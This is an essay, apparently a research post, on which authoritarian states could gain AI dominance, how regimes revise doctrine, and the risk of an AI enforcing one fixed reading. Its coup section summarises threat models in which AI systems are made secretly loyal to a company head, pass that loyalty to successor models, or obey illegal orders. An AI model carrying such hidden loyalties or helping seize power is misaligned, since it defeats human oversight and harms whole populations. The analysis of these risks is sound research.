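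On 23 March 2022, girls' secondary schools in Afghanistan reopened, as the education ministry had promised. Within hours the leadership ordered them to close. In December, the government also banned women from universities. No other Muslim country had such a ban, and the head of Al-Azhar in Cairo, one of the highest authorities in Sunni Islam, said it contradicted Islamic law. Some senior Taliban agreed with him. In January 2025, the deputy foreign minister, Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, said publicly that nothing in Islamic law justified the ban, and reports soon followed that he had left the country.

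A single interpreter of doctrine can reverse himself quickly. In 1999, the Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, ordered his followers to protect two giant Buddhas carved into a cliff at Bamiyan some 1,400 years earlier, but in 2001 he ordered them to blow the statues up.

Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of 1992 names the Quran and the example of the Prophet as the country's constitution. But the king appoints the senior clerics, and the monarchy has changed how much power they have. After militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, the government gave clerics more control over schools and public behaviour. Since 2016, it has taken much of that control away.

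The Saudi government began its reforms by stripping the religious police of their power to arrest people. In 2017, the king announced that women would be allowed to drive and said most of the senior clerics had no religious objection, although leading clerics had defended the ban for decades. Cinemas reopened the next year after being closed for more than 35 years. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who led these changes, later said that Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab, the founder of the Saudi religious tradition, would have been the first to object to people who followed his writings blindly.

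These reforms gave Saudis no say in government. A few weeks before the driving ban ended, the police arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it. The authorities had already jailed prominent clerics, some of whom were fairly liberal. A later king with a different reading of the doctrine could presumably bring the old rules back.

Economic need explains part of the change, because oil prices had collapsed in 2014 and the Saudi government wanted investment, tourists and more women in work. The Taliban were much poorer and kept their ban even though it cost them foreign aid. So outside pressure moves some religious rulers and not others. A crown prince with AI dominance would not need tourists, and his reforms would depend on whether he personally disliked the old rules.

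### Stalin, Mao and their parties

Communist parties also have founding texts and official interpreters, and the Soviet party revised its doctrine within three years of Stalin's death. On 25 February 1956, Khrushchev told a closed session of the party congress that Stalin had built a cult around himself and murdered loyal communists. He said the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members whom the 1934 congress had elected to the Central Committee.

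Khrushchev justified his attack on Stalin by reading out Lenin's warning, written shortly before Lenin's death, that Stalin was too rude to lead the party and that his comrades should replace him. Khrushchev could therefore condemn the man who had interpreted Lenin for thirty years and still claim to be returning to Lenin. At the same congress, he abandoned the doctrine that war with the capitalist countries was inevitable, which mattered a good deal to people outside the Soviet Union. He did not question one-party rule or collective farming.

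The Chinese party moved even faster. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, his successor Hua Guofeng endorsed the "two whatevers", which committed the party to whatever policies Mao had decided and whatever instructions he had given. Deng's supporters answered with one of Mao's own sayings, "seek truth from facts". In May 1978, a newspaper essay argued that practice is the only test of truth. By that test, a good Maoist should drop any of Mao's policies that had failed in practice. Deng visited Japan and Singapore that autumn and saw how far ahead they were, and by the end of the year his side had won.

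The party took longer to settle what to say about Mao himself. Deng did not want to denounce Mao as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, because he thought discrediting Mao would discredit the party. After some 4,000 officials had discussed a draft, the Central Committee adopted a resolution in June 1981. It blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, which it described as the worst setback since 1949, but ranked his achievements above his mistakes. It also defined "Mao Zedong Thought" as the collective wisdom of the party. This definition excluded Mao's errors, so the party could reject them while remaining faithful to its doctrine.

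In 1979, Deng announced four principles that nobody was to challenge, including the leadership of the Communist Party. They resemble the unalterable clauses of Iran's constitution, and like Khomeini's ruling, they protected the regime while letting most of its policies change.

North Korea has been much more rigid, although its ideology is secular. Rule has passed from father to son twice, so no successor has had an obvious reason to denounce his predecessor. But its leader can still rewrite doctrine. For decades, the Kims called reunification with the South the nation's highest goal. In January 2024, Kim Jong Un abandoned that goal, and the authorities demolished the monument to reunification that his father had built in Pyongyang.

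### Do sacred texts bind more tightly?

A common view is that theocracies carry the greatest risk of lock-in, because a believer can't improve on the word of God. A communist party can admit that Marx was wrong about wages much more easily than a government whose authority comes from scripture can admit a mistake in scripture.

The psychology of fanatics gives this view some support. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues doubt that fanatics would take part in a "long reflection", a period of careful deliberation before anyone makes irreversible choices, because fanatics see nothing to deliberate about. Some writers hope such a period would improve the values of whoever controls advanced AI, but some fanatics might endorse the values they started with even after getting better information and unlimited time.

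*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who worries about people who would build an AI to promote their religion rather than help them question it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, advances in neuroscience could also let believers make their own faith almost impossible to shake, remove any wish to undo the change, and do the same to their children.

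Fanatics can treat a leader or a party as infallible, as well as a scripture. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Hitler, whose deputy Rudolf Hess declared that Hitler was always right, and many communists treated the party the same way. Their survey also found wishes for eternal punishment in largely secular China. Most of their argument therefore applies equally to a secular regime run by fanatics.

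A better argument for the special danger of theocracy is that its promises are harder to test. In 1961, the Soviet party promised that communism would exist in its essentials by 1980. When 1980 came, everyone could see that it didn't, and people mocked the party for it. No one can observe whether a promise of paradise after death is kept. Deng's test of practice also works best on a doctrine that is supposed to make people richer. A cleric who bans girls from school can say that God requires the ban, whatever it does to the economy.

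A scripture's long life doesn't show that its followers' values stayed the same, because people can completely change how they apply a text without changing its words. The medieval Catholic Church condemned lending at interest, but the modern Vatican has a bank. In 1864, Pope Pius IX listed freedom of worship among the errors of the age, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. The Quran is about 1,400 years old, while the Soviet Union lasted 69 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that religions and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy their key texts unchanged. But scriptures may have lasted so long because people could reinterpret them, while sacred texts that allowed no reinterpretation lost their followers.

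Of the regimes described here, two religious ones (Iran and Saudi Arabia) and two secular ones (the Soviet Union and China) made large revisions to their doctrine, while one of each kind (the Taliban and North Korea) mostly resisted pressure to change. Six cases chosen for their interest can't establish how often regimes revise their doctrine, but they suggest asking of any regime who has the authority to revise it and what would make that person want to.

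### An AI trained on one reading

If Iran had trained an AI jurist on the Guardian Council's rulings in 1987 and given it the final say over legislation, the AI would have blocked the labour law in 1988, in 1990 and every year since. If Iran had trained it a few months later, on Khomeini's letter, it would have approved almost anything the state's rulers needed. Scripture and Article 4 are the same in both cases, so the choice of training data would have determined the country's law for as long as the AI had the final say.

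This supports the claim that the interpreter matters more than the text. Human interpreters have been the weak point in every attempt to make a doctrine permanent. They grow old, quarrel, notice that a policy is failing, and can have personal reasons to want change, such as daughters who want to go to school. An AI with a fixed reading would do none of these things, so putting one in charge of interpretation would be a greater change than adding another unalterable clause.

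The text would still matter somewhat, because a detailed legal code leaves an AI's trainers less room for choice than a book of proverbs does. It might even matter more than before, because officials have long softened harsh laws by not enforcing them, whereas an AI could enforce every line. But no existing scripture or party programme covers whether a digital mind can inherit property or who owns an asteroid. Somebody would have to decide how the AI should extend the doctrine to such cases, and would in effect be its interpreter.

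Freezing a founder's views is a poor choice because founders change their minds. Khomeini opposed votes for women in the early 1960s and accepted them in 1979. An AI trained on his earlier writings would have overruled him. Designers could avoid this by preserving a procedure for revision instead of a list of answers. For instance, they could train the AI on several schools of Islamic law and let a future assembly choose among them. In MacAskill's essay for Forethought, the values that persist can include a procedure for how they should change.

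Rulers would differ in how much they wanted such an AI. Khomeini in 1988 would not have wanted one that enforced religious law against him. A leader who mainly wants power will prefer an AI that obeys him to one that obeys a text, and his values will then last as long as he does, which could be a very long time. A sincere believer has more reason to accept an AI that constrains him, especially if he is dying and distrusts his heirs, whereas a kleptocrat has no doctrine that he wants to outlive him. This difference is probably the strongest reason to expect more lock-in from theocracies than from other regimes, setting aside whether a theocracy could build the AI.

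Some secular rulers try to protect their doctrine from being repudiated. In 2013, Xi Jinping told party officials that the Soviet Union had collapsed partly because its people had repudiated Lenin and Stalin, and his government has since made it an offence to insult the party's heroes. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have also required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". At present, the rules mostly lead chatbots to avoid certain subjects, and party leaders still decide what the values are. If they ever gave an AI the final say over those values, nobody could revise Xi's doctrine as Deng revised Mao's.

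## Which authoritarian states could reach AI dominance

How firmly a regime holds its doctrine matters much less to the rest of the world if the regime has no chance of AI dominance. The Taliban may never change their position on girls' schools, but Afghanistan builds no advanced AI models and has very little computing power. China is the only autocracy whose models come close to the best in the world, and even China is far from being so powerful that other states could not resist it.

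### What dominance would take

A state needs chips to train and run AI models, electricity for the chips, skilled researchers, and a lot of money. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, a chip the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates the world's total at 17.1 million and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that stopped adding chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share within a year.

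Foreigners can block a state's access to many of these things. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Since 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the best chips from China. These controls forbid companies to ship certain goods without a licence.

A state that got ahead would also have to stay ahead. Rivals might copy its models, or hack or bomb its data centres. Several possible rivals have nuclear weapons, so the leader would need a way to disable those weapons or make nuclear threats ineffective. A country with only slightly better AI than everyone else would be far from able to do this.

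A small lead could still grow into dominance if growth accelerates as it does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, so it matters a great deal who is ahead when the acceleration begins.

### How far behind China's models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model with the top score since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

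Many other estimates of China's lag actually measure the lag of open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

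Those two figures give rather different impressions. A lag in months can look short just before the leader's next release. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November, so Kimi was five months behind. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Kimi was then 6.6 points behind, and OpenAI had taken more than eight months to gain 8 points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain, though, and the error ranges for Kimi and GPT-5.5 overlap.

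In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute concluded in July 2026 that the lag in cyberattack skills was four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as an American model released almost seven months before it. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but less capable than newer American models.

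The institute acknowledges that its tests cover only cyber skills and use simulated networks that nobody is defending. Its testers also did not tune the Chinese models for best performance, so they probably underestimated them slightly. The biggest omission favours China, since the lag does not show whether Chinese developers can match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

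A later test suggests that they had not done so by July. The British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Yet Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in general intelligence tests that month. By September it had slipped to ninth because American companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

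The percentage gap between the best American and Chinese models varies with the test used, and it doesn't measure how long China would take to catch up. Some widely quoted figures are very small. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's annual AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a similar estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on a set of tests called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. But scores bunch together when a test is easy enough for good models to answer most of it. On a different set of tests later that autumn, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%.

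These tests compare only released models, and companies on both sides may have better ones in private. The tests also can't show how a developer reached its score. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Several of China's leading companies deny relying on it. Distillation can keep a developer close behind the leader, but it helps little in overtaking, because a developer that has caught up has no better model to learn from.

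American companies have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that this and Chinese companies' loss of access to chips could increase the lag of open-weight models to nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated in September. That is a journalist's projection, but the better measures put China roughly four to nine months behind, and it is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

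### China's shortage of chips

China is further behind in chips than in models. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a different Epoch dataset, in which China owns about 11% of AI computing, and assumes that this will rise to about 15% by 2031. The 11% is a share of the electricity the chips use, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips do less work per watt. But because the dataset counts chips by owner, it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it may miss smuggled ones.

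Epoch AI calculated that five American companies alone owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, about six and a half times China's share. If computing keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it takes about a year and a half to grow that much. By this very rough comparison, China has as much computing now as those five companies had a year and a half ago, yet its models are less than a year behind. Chinese developers are probably using their chips more efficiently, renting chips abroad, and learning from American models.

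China's own chips are improving, but Nvidia's are improving too. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's next AI chip with Nvidia's newest:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at low precision (thousand trillion operations per second) | 2 | 35–50 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 19–22 |

China would need 18 to 25 of Huawei's chips to match the peak speed of one of Nvidia's. The gap in practice may be smaller, since chips often wait for data from memory, and Nvidia's advantage in memory speed is only about five to one. China could compensate by building many more chips, but it doesn't yet make enough. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Each is somewhat less powerful than an H100, so that output would add about 3% to the world's 17.1 million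 H100-equivalents.

The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips available to them. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but that they held back after guidance from Beijing. The government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and reportedly feared that the American ones contained hidden vulnerabilities.

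Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the three months to late October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would raise China's computing power by almost a third if its share of the world total is 11%. A government that thought the race would be over in two years would surely have let them in. Beijing seems to be preparing for a longer contest in which it doesn't depend on American suppliers.

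Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries bought American chips and rented time on them to Chinese customers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans companies from exporting to China.

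In November 2026, the American export control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule to limit how much advanced computing Chinese companies can rent. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more computing than about 750 H100s provide, which is far too little to train a leading model. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that the rule applies anywhere in the world, and even to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models for lack of chips. But the United States loosened its controls in 2025 and could do so again, so today's shortage is weak evidence of China's position in ten years.

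### Money, researchers, power and factories

American companies also have far more to spend. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out government spending, but even with a high estimate of that spending, $56 billion, China's total would be less than a quarter of the American one.

China has many capable researchers, but a good number work in America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study in which 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to try out ideas. A few prominent people, such as the head of Moonshot, have returned to China.

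China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian doubts that this often-cited advantage matters much yet. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and spare power is no use without chips. Abundant power does make inefficient chips more practical to run. It would become much more important if China learned to make enough chips while American companies were still struggling to connect data centres to the grid.

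The strongest argument that China could reach AI dominance is its manufacturing capacity. China produces close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods and in 2024 installed more than half of all new industrial robots, while the United States installed about 6%. A software lead does not automatically produce drones, ships or power stations. If the two countries' AI systems were about equally good, China could probably put them to work in the physical world sooner and on a much larger scale. The United States would need time to build more factories, even though it has the money and advanced AI could supply the know-how it lacks, and China would be expanding its own in the meantime.

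China could also gain by slowing the United States down. TSMC makes some AI chips in Arizona, but most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war or blockade could cut American companies off from most of their new chips. China would also lose supplies and trade, and would still own far fewer chips than the Americans. But export controls have already forced China to manage without TSMC, so losing the company's factories might hurt it less than the United States.

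### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and plenty of money, and they have chosen to buy American AI instead of trying to rival it. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the president's brother, is building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, the same month.

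The US government decides how many chips either country gets. In November 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each if they met security and reporting rules. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, one company's allowance would be about 0.6% of the world's computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule also restored an older licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to several groups of countries. Both monarchies belong to one of those groups.

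Either government could seize the chips on its territory, and nobody could easily stop it, but it would gain little because no more chips would arrive. At the present rate of growth, a country that seized 1% of the world's computing power and could not add more would have a share of less than 0.1% after two years. Both countries rely on American protection, and their data centres are within range of Iranian missiles.

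They could still gain a good deal of influence. A ruler who hosts much of another country's AI can demand something in return, and Gulf investment funds own stakes in several American AI companies. But this would make them important partners of a dominant state without giving them control over how it uses its AI, much as they have been important oil suppliers without controlling what their customers do with the oil.

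### Russia, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan

The United States and China account for almost all the computing used to train the leading models in one of Epoch's databases, according to a chart by Poleg. The database covers only models that Epoch knows about and considers notable, but Russia is unlikely to have a secret model that rivals them, because it would have to buy huge numbers of chips from abroad.

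The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the United States puts Russia, Iran and North Korea under the same restrictions as China. Afghanistan is also in that group. Russia has good mathematicians and large technology companies. The supercomputer that Yandex switched on in 2021, then the country's fastest, had about 1,600 Nvidia chips of an older type, equal to perhaps 500 H100s. That is less than a single Chinese company can still rent abroad without a licence. Russia has probably smuggled in more chips since then, but its economy is only about 2% of the world's, and a war absorbs much of its government's spending. Its nuclear weapons give it a much better chance of preventing someone else's dominance than of achieving its own.

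Althaus and colleagues estimate that the three countries with clearly fanatical regimes today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) together produce about 0.5% of the world's output. A matching share of the world's computing would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents, and they almost certainly have far fewer. Even before the strikes of 2026, Iran had to close offices and schools because it could not supply enough electricity. The Taliban cut off the internet across Afghanistan for two days in 2025.

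North Korea is unusual because it has first-rate hackers. In February 2025, they stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from a single exchange, which would pay for 50,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. The government's obstacles to building a large data centre are therefore smuggling in the chips, finding power in a country where blackouts are routine, and hiding the site from satellites, rather than a lack of money.

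### Stealing a model

Hackers might do better to steal a finished model's weights, which fit on a few hard drives even if the model cost billions of dollars to train. Copying the weights gives them the whole model, while distillation yields only an imitation. No government is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights, but several would like to, and a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it.

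A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model. If the owner can run a million copies and the thief has 1% as much computing power, the thief can run 10,000. Those might be very useful for designing weapons or attacking banks. But the owner's million copies would keep working, including on the next model, and the stolen one may be out of date within a few months. To keep up, the thief would have to steal every new model, while the owner's defences would probably be improving.

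Stealing a model would help China far more than North Korea, because China has enough chips to run it on a large scale and enough researchers to build on it. If the theft came just as AI began to speed up its own development, it could eliminate most of the American lead when that lead mattered most.

Poor regimes can already download fairly good models for free. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The open-weight models largely complied with requests, and AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This lets any government do more damage than before, but it doesn't bring any of them closer to dominance, because every other government can download the same models.

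### If progress is slow

States that lag in AI would have a better chance if AI took decades to become powerful enough for dominance. China would have time to build its own advanced chip factories. Other countries might grow rich or change their alliances. A seven-month lag would also matter less, because AI would improve little in that time.

A deliberate slowdown could have a similar effect. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. She thinks this fear is overdone, because a months-long pause would not give China the chips and memory it lacks, and without them its other strengths would not add up to a lead. She is probably right about a short pause, but the argument is much weaker over ten years, because China might fix the shortage in that time.

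Slow progress would give more states a chance at dominance, but it would also make it less likely that any state achieves it, and probably none would. A country can gain an overwhelming lead only if its rivals can't copy its advances in time, and when progress is slow they usually can. Slow progress would also leave time for governments to fall. In early 1976, Mao was still alive, the Shah ruled Iran, and the Soviet Union looked permanent, so a ranking of today's regimes would be little help in predicting which ones could compete for dominance fifty years from now.

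### A coup in a leading democracy

A country that already leads in AI could also become an autocracy through a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

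They describe three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. Suppose an army buys robots in a hurry, and their makers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Some of them might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them are running weapons.
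- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They may need only a small part of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of it.

All of this requires AI that is better than top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and the first two routes also require governments and armies to depend on it. The danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the others. When several companies have similar models, as they do in the United States now, each can help check the rest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think precautions such as testing models for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from more than one supplier could make the risk very low. They also point out that a leader determined to seize power could remove some of these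 precautions first.

The leaders of a coup in the country with the best AI might go on to control the rest of the world. They might already hold elected office when they seize power. A coup there is the only way an autocracy could start with most of the world's AI chips, and the new regime would not have to overcome export controls or catch up with another country.

Nobody can say exactly what kind of autocracy an AI-enabled coup in the United States would produce. The leader would be a boss or a strongman in Weeks's scheme, because nobody could reliably remove him, but his aims are much harder to guess. Hitler and Lenin needed large movements to win power, and those movements published their doctrines, so people had some warning. A leader who seized power with AI would not need anyone to share his beliefs and might have kept them secret. He could be a fairly decent person who was convinced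 that his rivals would do worse, or a sadist who had hidden it well. His attitude to foreigners would matter enormously, because Americans are only about 4% of humanity.

A coup of this sort could also happen in China, so a Chinese lead would not guarantee rule by a party committee.

### A rough ranking

Among today's autocracies, China is by far the most likely to reach AI dominance, although the United States is more likely to do so. China has about a tenth of the world's computing power, good models, the world's largest industrial base, and a government that can direct all of them. To overtake the United States, it would probably need something like a long slowdown in AI development, a well-timed theft of AI technology, a war that cut off the supply of Taiwan's chips, or a breakthrough in making its own chips.

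I rank a new autocracy in the United States second, though it might belong first. The evidence for it is almost entirely theoretical, because no one has carried out a coup with AI, but the plotters would start from the strongest position in the world. If the United States were four times as likely as China to gain dominance, a one-in-four chance that someone there would seize power with AI would make dominance by a new American autocracy as likely as dominance by China. One in four seems too high to me on present evidence, but one in twenty does not seem absurd.

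The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are far behind because they depend on chips that another government can withhold. Russia is probably behind them, since it has neither the chips nor a supplier. Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan have almost no chance on their own. One of them could reach dominance only if several unlikely things happened together, or after so much time that the regime might no longer exist. If a fanatical regime does reach AI dominance, it will therefore most likely be a new one, formed when fanatics take over a powerful country or a coup puts a fanatic in charge of one.

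The order at the bottom of this list is fairly certain, because only a huge error in the figures would change it. The gap between China and the United States is much less certain. It depends on export rules that Washington has changed repeatedly, on factories that China is still building, and on how soon AI begins to improve itself quickly. The present lead could be decisive if that happens before China has time to close it.

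## Why an average over all autocracies misleads

An average that counts every dictatorship once gives North Korea and Afghanistan the same weight as China, although China is far likelier to reach AI dominance. To estimate how good or bad autocratic dominance would be, we should instead weight each type of autocracy by its chance of being the one that gains it:

V = Σ P(type | dominance) × V(type)

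P(type | dominance) is that chance, V(type) is the expected value of the future that would follow, and Σ means we add up the results for all types.

People often use a shortcut instead of this sum, such as weighting each type by how common it has been in history or asking what one typical dictatorship would do with AI. Either shortcut can give a badly wrong answer.

### An invented example

A future with nobody in it has a value of 0, and a good, free future has a value of 100. A future with a negative value contains so much suffering that it is worse than an empty one. All the numbers in the table are invented.

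| | Value | Weight by history | Weight by chance of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Kleptocratic | 15 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Theocratic | −20 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Revolutionary | −1,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **Expected value** | | **−28.5** | **31.9** |

With the historical weights, the sum is 20 + 4.5 − 3 − 50 = −28.5, which is worse than an empty future. With the other weights, it is 36 + 1.2 − 0.3 − 5 = 31.9. The second set follows from the first if a kleptocracy is about a seventh as likely as a developmental autocracy to gain dominance, and a theocracy and a revolutionary regime are each about an eighteenth as likely. We multiply each historical weight by that relative chance, then rescale the results to add up to one.

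Someone who pictures a typical autocracy will get 40 in both columns, because the developmental type is the most common in each. That is fairly close to the other column's average of 31.9, but it is nearly 70 points too high for the historical column, where 95% of the regimes score above the average.

The total of 31.9 is also sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Suppose 3% of developmental autocracies turn revolutionary after gaining dominance. The value of the developmental type then falls from 40 to 0.97 × 40 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 8.8, and the total falls to 3.82. At 3.4%, the total would be about zero. In these cases, most of the danger comes from regimes that looked safe at the start, because there are so many more of them.

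A 3% risk is plausible even for a regime that has been sensible for decades, because small annual risks add up. If a regime has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning revolutionary each year, it has about a 3% chance of doing so within 30 years and a 9.5% chance within a century. At 9.5%, the total would be −57.

The total also depends on how bad the worst regimes would be. If no regime changes type, the total is 36.4 when we value the worst regimes at −100 instead of −1,000, and −13.1 when we value them at −10,000. The example also leaves out unexpectedly good outcomes. If 1% of developmental autocracies produced a future worth 1,000, the total would rise by 8.6. But such a future would be ten times as good as a good free one, and it is hard to see why an autocracy would be the way to get it.

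### Where the weights come from

The historical weight of 5% for revolutionary regimes has some basis in fact. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way searched a list of 355 autocracies since 1900 for regimes born of social revolution, in which a mass movement violently overthrew the old regime, the state collapsed, and the new rulers tried to transform society by force. They found 20, including two that were too short-lived to make the list.

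But the share of revolutionary autocracies depends on whether we count regimes or years of rule. Revolutionary autocracies lasted nearly three times as long as others on average, and 71% of them survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the rest. If they are 5% of regimes but last three times as long, they account for about 14% of the years of autocratic rule. Raising their weight to 14% and scaling down the other weights to fit lowers the historical average in the example from −28.5 to about −121.

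Levitsky and Way's category is also a poor match for a value of −1,000. It includes Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, but also Mexico under the party that ruled until 2000, and Rwanda since 1994. It leaves out North Korea, and it leaves out Nazi Germany because the Nazis came to power through existing institutions. This is reasonable for a study of why regimes last, but it means we can't use the frequency of revolutionary regimes as the frequency of terrible ones.

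The chance of dominance is also hard to estimate. A regime's share of the world's wealth or computing power is a sensible first estimate, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to adjust it both up and down. Fanatics are more willing than others to use extreme measures, which might help them seize a lead, but their dogma can hold back science. The Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and Althaus and colleagues consider this one reason the German nuclear programme failed.

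The table also omits dictatorships that don't exist yet, such as one that came to power through an AI-enabled coup in the United States. We can't tell what type of regime this would be, but we could crudely give it the historical average of −28.5. If it had a 20% chance of being the autocracy that gained dominance, the total would be 0.8 × 31.9 − 0.2 × 28.5 = 19.8. With a 50% chance, the total would be 1.7. Past dictators rose to power in other ways, so their average may be wrong for this one. Still, our uncertainty about this regime could easily affect the total more than everything we know about Iran.

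### When a few cases make up most of the total

In the historical column of the example, revolutionary regimes are 5% of the cases but account for 94% of the harm. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Deaths in mass killings since 1800 follow this pattern, and so do deaths in war, which researchers have studied more closely.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war caused about 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million. That one war adds about 175,000 deaths to the average for all 95, an amount 22 times the median.

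For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fit a power law. The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to

x^(−α)

and Clauset estimates α at 1.53. On this curve, wars above a given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the step before. If the curve went on forever, the average would be infinite, and the average of the wars we had seen would never settle down however many we recorded.

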